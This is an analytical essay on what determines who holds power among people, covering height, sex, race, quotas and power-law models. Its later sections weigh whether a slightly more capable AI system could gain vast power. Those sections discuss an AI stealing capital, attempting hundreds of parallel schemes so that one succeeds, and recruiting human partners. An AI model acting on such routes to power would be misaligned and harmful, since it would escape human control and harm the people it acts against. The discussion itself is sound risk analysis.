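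He might still be right about politics. The standard deviation of height among young white American men is about 7 cm, so presidents have been roughly one SD taller than other men of their generation. A president is the most powerful person among millions, or about 5 SDs above average in power, which implies a correlation of about 0.2 between height and power, close to the Swedish figure. About one man in six was taller than the average president of his generation, so the most powerful people are generally not the tallest, just as they are not the most intelligent.

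No comparable figure exists for presidents' intelligence, since more than half took office before Binet devised his intelligence test. Presidents would exceed the average by more in intelligence than in height on this measure if their mean IQ were above about 115, which seems likely because so many were lawyers or generals.

Antonakis argues that voters do not choose presidents for their intelligence, citing a correlation of 0.55 between estimates of presidents' intelligence and ratings of their greatness. If voters had selected only very intelligent people, he reasons, the restricted range of intelligence would have made the correlation much lower. This suggests that presidents differ a good deal in intelligence, but they could still be well above average. The correlation may also be too high, because anyone estimating the intelligence of a long-dead president already knows how his presidency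 turned out.

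## Sex and race

Sex and race are status cues, as height is, but unlike height, they have often determined people's legal rights. Many governments have barred women, or people of a particular race, from voting, holding office or owning land. To explain who holds power, researchers therefore need to consider rules, property and family life as well as the impressions people make.

### Who holds power now

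Women lead about one country in seven. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Only 1 in 7 countries is led by a woman* (2026), which uses counts made with UN Women, reports that 28 countries had a woman as head of state or government and 101 had never had one.

| Position, January 2026 | Held by women |
|---|---|
| Members of parliament | 27.5% |
| Cabinet ministers | 22.4% |
| Speakers of parliament | 19.9% |
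| Heads of state or government | about 1 country in 7 |

Women's share of ministerial posts probably overstates their share of power in cabinets. Women run 90% of ministries for gender equality and 73% of those for family and children's affairs, while men hold nearly all the posts in defence, justice and economic affairs.

In business, too, the share of women falls with seniority. *What prevents women from reaching the top?* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg, 2022) cites a 2020 count of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Women were 45% of the workforce, 27% of executives and senior managers, and 6% of chief executives.

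There is no comparable worldwide count for race, because countries classify people differently and some, such as France, do not record race in their census. In the United States, non-Hispanic white people make up a little under 60% of the population but held about three-quarters of the seats in the Congress elected in 2024.

Differences in ability cannot explain why women's share of power varies so much between countries and from year to year. Fourteen countries have as many women as men in cabinet, and eight have no women ministers. In Kyrgyzstan, women's share of parliamentary seats rose by 12.9 percentage points in 2025, too short a time for the abilities of Kyrgyz women to have changed much. The world average moves slowly partly because few countries renew their parliaments in any one year. Only 49 did in 2025, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Women's representation in parliament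 sees sluggish gains* (2026).

Quotas for women seem to matter a good deal. The Inter-Parliamentary Union found that, in parliamentary chambers renewed in 2025, women made up an average of 30.9% of those elected or appointed where there was some form of quota and 23.3% where there was none. The difference may be partly because countries that were already electing more women are more willing to adopt quotas.

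### Law, conquest and property

Legal exclusion is the simplest way for a group to keep power. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, and Black South Africans, the large majority of the country's people, could not until 1994. Under such laws, an excluded person's ability made no difference to their chance of holding office.

Conquest can also keep able people out of power. No Indian ever served as viceroy of British India, however talented. Britain took India with the help of money, ships, local allies and an army made up largely of Indian soldiers. These advantages belonged to organisations, so the conquest is little evidence of how an average British person would have compared with an average Indian on a test of reasoning.

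An unequal distribution of power can outlast the law that produced it. When apartheid ended, Black South Africans gained the vote, but most land and large companies stayed with the people who already owned them. Someone who inherits a company also inherits its relationships with customers and bankers, and perhaps friends who can recommend people for jobs. These advantages can persist even if the heir is no more able than anyone else and nobody treats applicants unfairly today.

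### Children and careers

Keloharju and colleagues used Swedish records to follow 142,712 people born between 1962 and 1975 who had degrees in business, economics or engineering, the most common fields for CEOs. In 2015, 2.25% of the men but only 0.71% of the women ran a company with more than ten employees and at least one other executive.

About 57% of the women had a degree in business or economics, the best preparation for becoming a CEO, compared with 28% of the men. But fewer women had managed production or sales, the usual routes to the top job, and more had managed personnel. Women had also spent 16% of the period on leave, unemployed or outside the labour force, compared with 9% for men, and most of the difference was parental leave.

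Keloharju and colleagues then estimated how much of the gap would disappear if women and men had the same backgrounds. Time away from work accounted for 26% of the gap, the kinds of executive jobs people had held for 22%, and other experience for 5%. Women were better educated, which reduced the explained share by 12 percentage points, so all the characteristics together explained 40%.

Having children made a large difference. The gap between men and women was 1.83 percentage points among parents and 0.53 points among people without children. Since men and women in the sample were about equally likely to have children, these figures imply roughly the following chances of being a CEO:

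| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| With children | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| Without children | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Mothers were somewhat more likely than childless women to run a company, so having children does not in itself rule out a top job. Fathers, however, did much better than everyone else. Parents and childless people may differ in health, income or ambition, which would affect both columns. Time away from work explained 41% of the gap between fathers and mothers, and women's attachment to work was still below men's ten years after the first birth.

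Childless men were still about twice as likely as childless women to be CEOs, and nothing the researchers measured explained that difference. Possible reasons include preferences, skills that do not appear in the records, and discrimination. Even the explained part of the gap may partly reflect discrimination, since a woman who expects a board to pass her over has less reason to put her career before her husband's.

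In a survey of 192 of the graduates, 9% of women and 2% of men said they had experienced sex discrimination at work. Keloharju and colleagues doubt that something so uncommon could directly cause such a large gap. The survey is weak evidence, because the sample was small, few respondents can have been close to a top job, and candidates seldom learn why a board chose someone else.

An earlier working paper, *What Prevents Female Executives from Reaching the Top?* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and Tåg, 2017), compared men and women who were already executives. It found that women in their forties were about half as likely as the men to run a large company and about a third less likely to be high earners, although the women appeared better qualified. Their progress had slowed in the five years after their first child was born. If the women were at least as able as the men, the gap must come from something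 that happened during their careers.

Inheritance also adds to the gap. Among graduates in the 2022 study whose parents had owned a company, differences in executive experience explained more of the gap between men and women than they did among other graduates, as one would expect if parents gave sons better jobs in the business than daughters. Time away from work also explained more of the gap, possibly because daughters who do not expect to take over the company put their own families first.

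### Status characteristics theory

Laws, property and time away from work still leave a question about what happens when people of different sexes or races sit in the same meeting with the same qualifications. The sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues at Stanford University developed status characteristics theory to answer it, and Cecilia Ridgeway later extended it. A status characteristic is any difference between people, such as sex or race, that a culture associates with being more or less competent. The theory describes how it affects a group that is working on a shared task:

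1. **Notice:** Members notice the characteristic because it distinguishes them from one another, or because they associate it with the task.
2. **Expectation:** They assume that people from the higher-status group will be better at the task, even if nothing connects the two. The assumption holds unless something shows that it is wrong.
3. **Combination:** They combine it with whatever else they know, such as someone's training or past results, and arrive at a rough ranking of how useful each person is likely to be.
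4. **Behaviour:** They ask the people near the top of this ranking for their opinions more often, interrupt them less and give way to them in disagreements. People near the bottom of it speak less, partly because they expect less of themselves.
5. **Credit:** The group adopts more of the high-ranked members' ideas, so those members appear to have contributed most, and everyone's expectations seem correct.

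Suppose an engineer and a nurse serve on a jury. Neither job has much to do with weighing testimony, but other jurors may ask the engineer to explain the evidence, and after an hour the engineer will have said more and may well be leading the discussion. This can happen without anyone disliking nurses, and the nurse may even agree that the engineer should lead.

Unlike an account based on prejudice, the theory predicts that the effect depends on the task. Men should have their greatest advantage at work that people think of as masculine, and women should do as well or better at work that people associate with women. Clear evidence of a person's skill should also shrink the effect, since group members combine it with their assumptions.

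Researchers usually test the theory with pairs of strangers who cannot see each other. Each participant judges which of two nearly identical patterns contains more white, hears that the partner disagrees, and may then change the answer. The experimenters invent the disagreements, so only the participant's beliefs about the partner vary. Participants keep their own answer less often when they think the partner has higher status. This design isolates the effect of expectations very well, but judging patterns for an hour differs greatly from a career, in which colleagues have years to find out what someone can do.

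Ridgeway also asked how a difference between groups comes to carry status. Suppose one group happens to own more than another. When members of the two groups meet, the richer person will often have better information or equipment and end up in charge. After enough such meetings, both groups may come to believe that the richer group is more capable, and apply this belief even to its members who have no money. If she is right, conquest or a discriminatory law can create a belief about ability that remains after the law is gone.

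### Fictitious job applications

Real job applicants differ in many ways, so economists measure unequal treatment by sending employers fictitious applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 of them for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. A computer chose the names, schools and work histories at random, so the two groups' qualifications were equal on average.

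Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names. A Black applicant would therefore need to send about 11 applications to get as many replies as a white applicant would get from 10.

In such experiments, a distinctive name may suggest a poor family as well as a race. Parents' income and education vary between names that are equally typical of one race, so Kline and colleagues checked whether employers replied more often to some of these names than to others. They found no clear differences, which suggests that employers were reacting mainly to race.

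The gap is much smaller than earlier experiments suggested. A 2017 review of American studies, which Kline and colleagues cite, concluded that white applicants typically received 36% more replies than Black applicants. In the new experiment, they received 9% more. Very large companies may discriminate less than small ones. Applicants in the new experiment also had a high rate of replies overall, which makes the same gap in percentage points smaller as a proportion.

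Most companies had small gaps and a few had large ones. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. Gaps were much smaller at companies that contacted applicants from a central office, so how a company organises its hiring may matter as much as its managers' attitudes.

Men and women received equal numbers of replies on average, but there were large differences between companies. Some favoured men and about as many favoured women. Clothing shops tended to prefer women, and wholesalers of durable goods tended to prefer men. Status characteristics theory predicts this kind of pattern, in which the favoured sex depends on the type of work. However, the companies may have been guessing what their customers wanted, since both the racial and the sex gaps were larger in industries where staff deal with people.

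These were junior jobs, and a reply is only the first step toward getting one. The experiment therefore gives no direct evidence about how boards choose chief executives or how parties choose candidates. It does show that two people who are equally qualified on paper can have unequal chances of getting a reply.

### Quotas and competence

If selection already favoured the ablest people, forcing a party to choose more women would lower the quality of its politicians. Besley, Folke and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Gender Quotas and the Crisis of the Mediocre Man*. They studied Sweden's Social Democratic Party, which in 1993 required its local branches to alternate men and women on their lists of candidates for municipal councils.

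Besley and colleagues start from the incentives of a local party leader, who has great influence over the list. Good candidates win votes, but they may also replace the leader. In simplified form, a leader survives if

r + ε < l

where l is the leader's competence, r is the share of competent people among the other candidates, and ε is bad luck, such as a scandal. A strong leader has a high l and can afford good colleagues. A weak leader is safer with a low r, and so has a reason to surround himself with mediocre people even if the party loses votes.

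To measure competence, the researchers compared each politician's income before any full-time political post with the incomes of people of similar age and education in the same industry and municipality. They classed politicians as competent if they did better on this measure than the median politician in their party. The measure is imperfect, since the men classed as competent had scored less than a quarter of a standard deviation higher than the others in the military's tests of cognitive ability and leadership. However, politicians classed as competent won more personal votes and kept their seats more often.

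The rule forced large changes on some branches and hardly any on others, so Besley and colleagues could compare them. Where women's share of the seats rose by an extra 10 percentage points, the share of competent men rose by 4.4 points. The estimate drops to 2.5 points without an adjustment for existing trends in each municipality. The share of competent women showed no clear change, although many more women held seats. The Conservatives and the Centre Party, which had no such rule, showed no similar improvement in the same municipalities.

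Much of the improvement seems to have come from the departure of weak male leaders, who were less likely to keep their positions where the rule had the most effect. More competent leaders replaced them and later chose more competent colleagues. The gains had disappeared by 2014, and Besley and colleagues do not know why.

Politicians' military test scores suggest that Swedish parties favour able candidates on the whole, but parties can still protect some mediocre men from competition.

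Evidence from Norway, which required companies to appoint more women to their boards, is less favourable to quotas. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar, cited by Keloharju and colleagues, found that share prices fell when the government announced the law and that companies then performed worse. Espen Eckbo and co-authors re-examined the share prices with different statistical methods and found no statistically significant fall. Two studies found that the new women directors had weaker measured qualifications than the men. A company that must quickly find directors from a group with little executive experience may have few candidates, whereas Swedish parties already had many women members.

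### Getting into the contest and winning it

A trait can determine who may compete without determining which competitors win. In a hypothetical town of 500 men and 500 women, both sexes have an average IQ of 100 and the same spread of scores. Only men may hold the town's ten offices, which go to the ten men with the highest IQs.

Sex and ability both strongly affect who holds office in the town. Every officeholder is a man, and ability alone determines which men hold office. About ten women are as able as the officeholders but have no power. A researcher who studied only the men would conclude that intelligence brings power, while one who compared the ablest women with the officeholders would conclude that it does not, and each would be right about part of the town.

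Ability can affect who reaches high office even when few women or racial minorities do. It helped Swedish men become chief executives, although many able women never competed for those jobs.

Being male can improve a person's chances of running a company as much as being highly intelligent does, or more. It is hard to tell which matters more, because the available figures cover different groups and companies. Swedish men in the top 17% for cognitive ability were about five times as likely as other men to run a large company. Among Swedish graduates, men were about three times as likely as women to run a company of any size above the minimum. In the S&P 500 in 2020, men were about 13 times as likely as women to be chief executive, relative to each sex's share of the workforce.

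The imaginary town also suggests why exclusion can last. Its ten officeholders have an average IQ of about 136, compared with about 140 if women could compete on equal terms. The difference is small because plenty of able men remain even when half the population is barred. It would be smaller still in a real contest, where ability is only one influence among many. With a correlation of 0.27 between ability and power, the officeholders would have an average IQ of about 110 with the ban and 111 without it.

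The economist Gary Becker argued that employers who discriminate harm their own businesses, so competition should reduce discrimination. Kline and colleagues found some support for this, since racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies. But if a company loses little by choosing its leaders from only half the population, rivals that consider everyone gain little advantage over it. The loss is larger when a company discriminates in filling thousands of jobs, and much larger for the people it turns away.

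Governments face even less pressure of this kind, because the people they exclude cannot vote against them. Those who hold power decide who else may compete for it, and they can keep doing so without being more able than the people they exclude. In 1959, Swiss men voted about two to one against women's suffrage in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by a similar margin. More men had become willing to share power with women, whose abilities had changed little in those twelve years.

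## Whether small advantages produce very unequal power

People differ much less in ability than in wealth or influence. A billionaire owns many thousands of times as much as a typical person, while nobody has an IQ ten times the average. Some people who expect AI systems to gain power cite this contrast in reply to critics. If small differences in ability lead to huge differences in results, a system slightly more able than any human might gain vast power, and a far more able one would be overwhelming. An online essay, *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, gives the example of Einstein, who was only a bit better at reasoning than other leading physicists but accomplished much more. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly appeals to "nonlinear returns to small intelligence advantages".

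People who argue that small advantages produce very unequal power often mention power laws, but they may mean either of two claims. The first is that power is very unequal, with a few people holding a large share of the total. The second is that power is proportional to ability raised to a fixed exponent. If the exponent is three, for example, doubling an agent's ability multiplies its power by eight. The argument about AI needs the second claim, but most of the evidence is about the first.

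### Unequal shares and rising returns

The economist Vilfredo Pareto found that large fortunes roughly follow a simple formula:

share of people with more than x = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest fortune in the group and α is the exponent. If α is 1.5, one person in eight has more than four times the minimum, because 4^1.5 = 8. A lower α means more inequality.

The formula also gives the share of all wealth that the richest people hold. Suppose that the richest fraction p of the population are those with more than x. Rearranging the formula gives x / m = p^(−1/α). As long as α is above 1, the average fortune in this rich group is x / m times the average in the whole population, so the group holds

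share of the total = p × p^(−1/α) = p^(1 − 1/α)

With an exponent of 1.5, the richest 1% hold 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the wealth. The table gives the results for other exponents. An exponent of 1.16 produces the "80-20" pattern, in which the richest 20% hold 80% of the wealth.

| Exponent α | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top person in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 1% |
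| 2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 5% | 0.01% |

Even the most unequal of these distributions leaves the top person with much less than everyone else combined. If power followed the same formula, a coalition could still defeat the most powerful person. Decisive power would require more than ordinary power-law inequality.

The claim about ability has a different formula:

power = c × ability^k

If power grows with the cube of ability (k = 3), an agent with twice the ability has eight times the power. To test this, researchers would need a scale of ability with a true zero, because "twice as able" has no meaning without one. IQ scores have no true zero because they only measure people relative to each other.

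Power can be very unequal even if ability has no effect on it. If a thousand equally able people divide a fortune by lottery, and the prizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the richest 1% will hold about 22% of the money, as in the table.

A fixed exponent also doesn't easily explain the inequality we see. Suppose IQ were a true scale, so that the most intelligent person in a million, with an IQ of about 171, had 1.71 times the average ability. With an exponent of k = 3, that person would have only five times the average power. The exponent would have to be about 17 to give them 10,000 times the average. Power might still rise steeply with ability on average, but the correlation between the two is modest, so most of the inequality among people would come from other things.

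### Small differences that multiply

The physicist William Shockley collected publication records from several research institutions. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reported that some scientists published at least fifty times as fast as others, a far greater difference than in how fast people can run a mile.

He suggested that a scientist has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: finding a good problem, working on it, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, writing adequately, learning from criticism, submitting the paper, and making the changes a journal asks for. Failing at any one of them means no paper. If p1 is the chance of clearing the first hurdle, and so on, then

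output is proportional to p1 × p2 × … × p8

Someone who is 50% better at all eight steps will publish about 26 times as much (1.5^8). The effect depends heavily on the size of the advantage. Someone who is 10% better at every step publishes about twice as much, and someone who is 1% better publishes only 8% more.

The advantage also has to extend to most of the steps. A commenter on *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, an ecologist's blog post, calculates that if the eight skills involved in publishing were unrelated, only 0.39% of researchers would be above average at all of them. General intelligence probably helps with several of these skills, which would make such researchers more common.

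In Shockley's model, one serious weakness can outweigh several strengths. Suppose an AI system is twice as good as a person at seven of the steps towards a position of power, but only a thousandth as good at the eighth, perhaps because no one will accept its signature. It would get 2^7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.13 times as far as the person. Commenters on the blog post point out that a collaborator can supply a missing skill, so the system would have a strong reason to find a human partner.

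The model also has a ceiling, because no chance can exceed 100%. Someone who clears each hurdle 70% of the time completes about 6% of the papers they attempt. A perfect researcher would complete them all, 17 times as many, and could improve further only by attempting more. The AI researcher François Chollet, quoted in Asia Times, has a similar view of intelligence. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, since improvements matter less as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. But he expects machines to have other advantages, such as speed, and a faster system could make many more attempts.

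High output does not always bring power. Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 mathematical papers, according to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of *The Science of Science*. He had no job or home and lived out of a suitcase. Shockley noticed that even pay varies much less than output, with the best-paid researchers earning perhaps 50 to 100% more than their colleagues. The laboratory or the public therefore got most of the benefit of an exceptional scientist's work.

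Multiplying many independent factors produces a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, rather than a strict power law. The two look alike except at the extreme top, where a log-normal distribution has fewer very high values. In 1926, Alfred Lotka fitted a power law with an exponent of about 2 to the publications of 6,891 chemists, but *Productivity of a Scientist* notes that telling the two apart often takes much more data than he had. *Leaky Pipelines*, an online collection of such models, warns that researchers who report power laws do not always check whether a log-normal curve fits better. The distinction matters when extending a human pattern to machines, because the two curves differ most in the cases furthest from ordinary experience.

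### Superstars and large companies

In 1981, the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how slightly better performers can earn far more than their rivals. A singer who performs only in concert halls reaches a limited audience, which leaves room for many other singers. Once people can buy recordings, everyone can hear the best singer for about the same price as the second best, so most people choose the best even when the difference in quality is small.

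AI could fit Rosen's theory well, because copying a finished model costs very little compared with developing it. A slightly better model might win most of the customers in a market, although the company selling it would need enough computing power to serve them, and some customers would accept a worse model at a lower price. The money would go to the company rather than to the model.

Elections divide the prize even more unequally, because a candidate with 51% of the vote gets the whole office. But a small advantage does not determine who wins. Suppose the better of two candidates would win by one percentage point on average, but luck shifts the margin with a standard deviation of five points. The better candidate will then win about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the two were equally good.

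In business, a small difference in talent can matter more in a larger organisation. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, built a model in which companies compete to hire chief executives. A chief executive of talent T adds value to a company of size S as follows:

added value = C × S × T

C is a constant, so the same person adds ten times as much value at a company ten times as large. Large companies can therefore outbid small ones, and the best manager ends up running the largest company.

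Gabaix and Landier then worked out how much talent must differ to explain what large American companies pay. If a company replaced the 250th best chief executive with the best, its value would rise by only 0.016%, or $16 million for a company worth $100 billion. But the best chief executive earns over 500% more than the 250th. The pay gap is this large because company sizes follow a power law with an exponent close to 1 (Zipf's law), which makes the largest company about 250 times the size of the 250th. In the model, pay rises with roughly the cube root of company size, so the chief executive of the largest company earns about 250^(1/3), or 6.3, times as much as the chief executive of the 250th.

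The pay of chief executives has risen and fallen with the value of companies, as the model predicts. Both grew about sixfold in the United States between 1980 and 2003. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later found that company value fell by 17% and pay by 28% during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009. Over the next two years, value rose by 19% and pay by 22%.

However, Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and company size rather than measuring it. Some economists think that chief executives are highly paid because they have too much influence over their own boards. Gabaix and Landier reply that, taken literally, this would mean the average American chief executive "steals" about 80% of their pay, which they find implausible. But pay could also follow company size if executives at larger companies had more money they could take. The traits that the Swedish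 military measured explained little of the variation in company size among chief executives, so any talent that matches managers to companies must consist largely of traits it did not measure.

Even if the model is right, it gives little reason to think that a slightly more able agent would gain vast power. The chief executive of the largest company controls enormous resources, but the company already had them. Nearly all of the power comes from the position, and a manager with almost the same talent would have almost the same effect in the same position.

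### How success leads to more success

Wealth, fame and office make it easier to get more of the same. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, or the Matthew effect, after a line in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Cumulative advantage was one reason Keuschnigg and colleagues expected ability to level off among top earners.

Cumulative advantage can magnify a real difference in ability. Suppose two investors start with equal sums, and the more skilful one earns 7% a year while the other earns 5%. After 50 years the first has 2.6 times as much. But cumulative advantage also magnifies a head start. If the less skilful investor begins with ten times as much money, the more skilful one needs about 122 years to catch up.

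It can also magnify chance, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) showed in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Their website let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download those they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. Others also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so they could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

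In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among people who chose without seeing the counts. Different songs also did well in different worlds. In a second experiment, the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore, and success became both more unequal and less predictable. Quality still mattered, as judged by the choices of people who could not see the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest.

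Salganik and colleagues conclude that Rosen's explanation of superstars is incomplete, because part of the inequality comes from people imitating one another. But MIT News describes a reanalysis by the MIT Media Laboratory that found a consistent measure of quality across the worlds and suggested that the organisation of the test websites might explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence did.

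Political support can grow in the same way as a song's popularity. Donors prefer candidates who look likely to win, and an officer may obey a new ruler mainly because other officers seem to be obeying. This can help an able newcomer, but it can also help a mediocre one who happens to get the first few supporters.

### A simulation of talent and luck

The best-known attempt to separate luck from ability in such a process is *Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018), which simulated 1,000 people, each with a fixed level of talent between 0 and 1. Talent followed a bell curve with an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Everyone began with 10 units of capital and stayed in one place for a 40-year career, while 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, moved around at random.

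Each unlucky event halved a person's capital. A lucky event doubled it only if the person used the opportunity, which happened with a probability equal to their talent. Someone with a talent of 0.6 used six lucky events in ten on average.

Capital became very unequally distributed. In a typical run, the 20 most successful people held 44% of it, and the top of the distribution looked like a power law. The most successful person finished with 2,560 units and had a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 100 runs, the most successful person had a talent above 0.8 in only 3% of cases.

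Pluchino and colleagues present this as proof that luck matters more than talent in reaching the very top. The simulation does show that a bell curve of talent plus repeated doubling and halving is enough to produce extreme inequality. This seriously weakens the case for treating inequality as evidence of steep returns to ability.

The conclusion about talent is weaker. Highly talented people seldom come first largely because they are rare, as people with very high IQs are. Only about 2% of the imaginary people have a talent above 0.8. Pluchino and colleagues ran the simulation 10,000 times and fitted a curve to the winners' talents, which averaged 0.667 with an SD of 0.09. Dividing that curve by the curve for the whole population shows how the chance of coming first varies with talent. A person with a talent of 0.7 is about twice as likely to win as one with a talent of 0.6, and a person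 with a talent of 0.9 is about four times as likely. Pluchino and colleagues acknowledge that talented people have better chances. The most talented person in each run also finished with 63 units on average, compared with 33 for people of average talent.

Under the simulation's rules, talent cannot help anyone avoid an accident, recover from one or look for opportunities. Real people can do all of these to some extent, and a capable AI system might do them better. *Contributions of Talent, Perspective, Context and Luck to Success* (2020) tested a more realistic case with a game in which players followed different strategies and rolled dice. Winners were still luckier than losers. But players with better strategies depended less on luck and could stay successful through long runs of bad rolls, while players with the weakest strategy needed both good luck for themselves and bad luck for their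 opponents.

An agent that can make many attempts also depends less on luck. A scheme with a 1% chance of success will probably fail, but an agent that can try 500 such schemes has a better than 99% chance that at least one will work. Copies of an AI system could make those attempts at the same time. The calculation holds only if the attempts are independent and failures don't warn anyone, and people might well improve their defenses after the first few failures.

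### Who would benefit from compounding

*Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* argues that compounding favours whoever is already ahead, which at the start would be existing companies and governments rather than an AI system. Those organisations could also use AI.

AI might even make the lead of people who own capital more secure. People who own factories or land have to share the proceeds with workers, whose skills they cannot own. If machines did the work, the owners could keep more of what their property produced. In *Machine intelligence and capital*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggests that machine intelligence could therefore lead to a "substantial crystallization of influence", in which whoever owns capital when it arrives keeps their share of influence for a long time. The world would then be very unequal, but people or their institutions would be at the top.

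An AI system could also benefit from compounding if it controlled the capital, either because its owners let it manage their affairs or because it stole what it needed. Compounding would then make an early mistake by the owners much more harmful, but it does not explain how the system would get control in the first place.

A company with the best AI might also use it to develop the next version sooner and increase its lead. This is the most plausible way for a small advantage in AI to become a large one. Whether it happens depends on how quickly rivals can copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or buy similar computers, and on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. A government could also intervene, since the company would still need the country's courts and power grid, and the government's permission to operate.

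All the examples of compounding among people involve competitors who are fairly close in ability. A reply to *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power* argues that money and connections matter so much in human societies because nearly all people are at the same level of intelligence when compared with a lizard such as the Gila monster. On this view, a much larger gap in intelligence might make up for a lack of resources in a way that differences between people cannot.

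### Scaling laws

AI researchers use "power law" for something else again. As developers train larger language models on more text, the models get better at predicting the next word, and the prediction error falls along a smooth curve. In simplified form,

error = A × (computing power)^(−b)

where A and b are constants. Researchers call this relation a scaling law. The exponent is negative and small, so the returns diminish.

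Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Ten times as much computing power would then reduce the error by only about 11%. Halving the error would take about a million (2^20) times as much. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* makes the general point that a model with twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) does not perform twice as well.

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* argues that multiplying these resources by a given factor adds about the same amount of ability each time. Some people take this as evidence that small advantages don't produce vast power. A commenter on the paper objects that the pattern may come from how researchers build tests. They seldom publish a test that models have already mastered, and any test with a maximum score leaves less room for improvement as scores rise.

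No one can forecast a model's future power from a scaling law, because the law describes prediction error. A small fall in error may make no difference to what a model can do, or it may let the model complete a long task that it previously failed because of one mistake. If a task has 100 steps and a single error ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in 37% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time succeeds in 90%. A developer would still have to find out separately whether the task gave the model any control over people or resources.

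## Whether human evidence applies to minds far more capable than ours

Studies of who gains power compare people with one another, and people may be too similar in intelligence to show how much it can matter. If the gap in intelligence between an AI system and people were far larger than the gaps among people, the system's intelligence might matter much more than a candidate's does in an election. Defenders of the AI argument often give this reply when critics point out that ability and power are only weakly linked among humans.

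### Range restriction beyond humans

Range restriction can hide how much a trait matters, as it may with height among professional basketball players. The correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership already accounts for leaders being a narrow sample of people. However, people may be a narrow sample of possible minds, in which case the correlation could understate how much intelligence matters across a wider range.

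Statisticians have a standard formula for estimating what a correlation would be in a more varied group. If ability and power are both in SDs, the straight line that best fits the human data is

power = r × ability + everything else

Ability then accounts for r² of the variance in power (the square of the SD), and everything else accounts for 1 − r². Suppose that ability varied u times as widely and nothing else changed. Ability's part of the variance would grow to r²u², and the correlation would become

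R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.27 and u = 5, this gives 1.35 / √2.75, or about 0.81.

| Spread of ability, compared with people | Correlation with power | Share of the variance in power due to ability |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.27 | 7% |
| 2 times | 0.49 | 24% |
| 5 times | 0.81 | 66% |
| 10 times | 0.94 | 89% |

Ability could therefore explain most of the differences in power within a mixed group of people and machines, even though it explains few of the differences in power among people.

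The formula assumes that each further SD of ability brings as much power as it does among humans, and that everything else that affects power varies no more than it does now. The two sides disagree about these assumptions. The benefit of ability might shrink at high levels, or it might grow if a system could invent weapons that nobody else had. A machine with no vote, bank account or legal rights would differ from people in much more than ability. If everything else also varied five times as widely, the correlation would stay at 0.27.

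In her list of counterarguments for AI Impacts, Katja Grace doubts that humans are nearly identical in ability. Her example is chess, where a player with an Elo rating 400 points above an opponent's should score about ten times as much as the opponent. Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random at 400 to 2,800 points, though the second figure rests on guesses from an online forum. Machines reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

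The human range in chess is therefore wide, but a machine does not have to go far beyond it to win nearly every game. The blogger titotal gives ratings of 3,549 for the program Stockfish 14 and 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* That lead is about a third of the range Grace gives for humans, yet it implies that Carlsen would score less than 2% against the program.

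### Extending the straight line

Critics can use the same correlation for an extrapolation of their own. If the line stays straight, an agent ten SDs above average in ability has an expected power of

0.27 × 10 = 2.7 SDs

About one person in 290, or 28 million people worldwide, has more power than that. The agent would have to be nearly 18 standard deviations above average in intelligence for its expected power to match that of the most powerful person in a million.

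This result doesn't contradict the correlation of 0.81, because both come from the same regression line. In a group with five times the human spread of ability, an agent ten human SDs above average is only two of the group's SDs above average. Correcting for range restriction raises the correlation but doesn't change how much power the line predicts for any agent. A correlation of 0.81 is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a machine would rule.

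The straight line is not good evidence of safety either. Suppose a chimpanzee is ten SDs below the average person in ability (the number is arbitrary). The line then predicts that it has about as much power as the least powerful of 290 randomly chosen people. That person may be very poor or in prison, but usually still has some legal rights and can ask others for help, whereas people can buy and cage a chimpanzee. The line fits differences between humans but seems to fail badly for differences between species, although language and accumulated knowledge may explain much of the failure.

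Both calculations also depend on an IQ scale that does not extend that far. Fewer than one person in 10^23 would have an IQ of 250, which is ten SDs above average, and only about 10^11 people have ever lived. No test has questions that could identify such a score, and nobody can say which abilities an agent with that score would have. Contests between a more skilled side and a side with more resources offer more direct evidence.

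### Chess against a stronger player with fewer pieces

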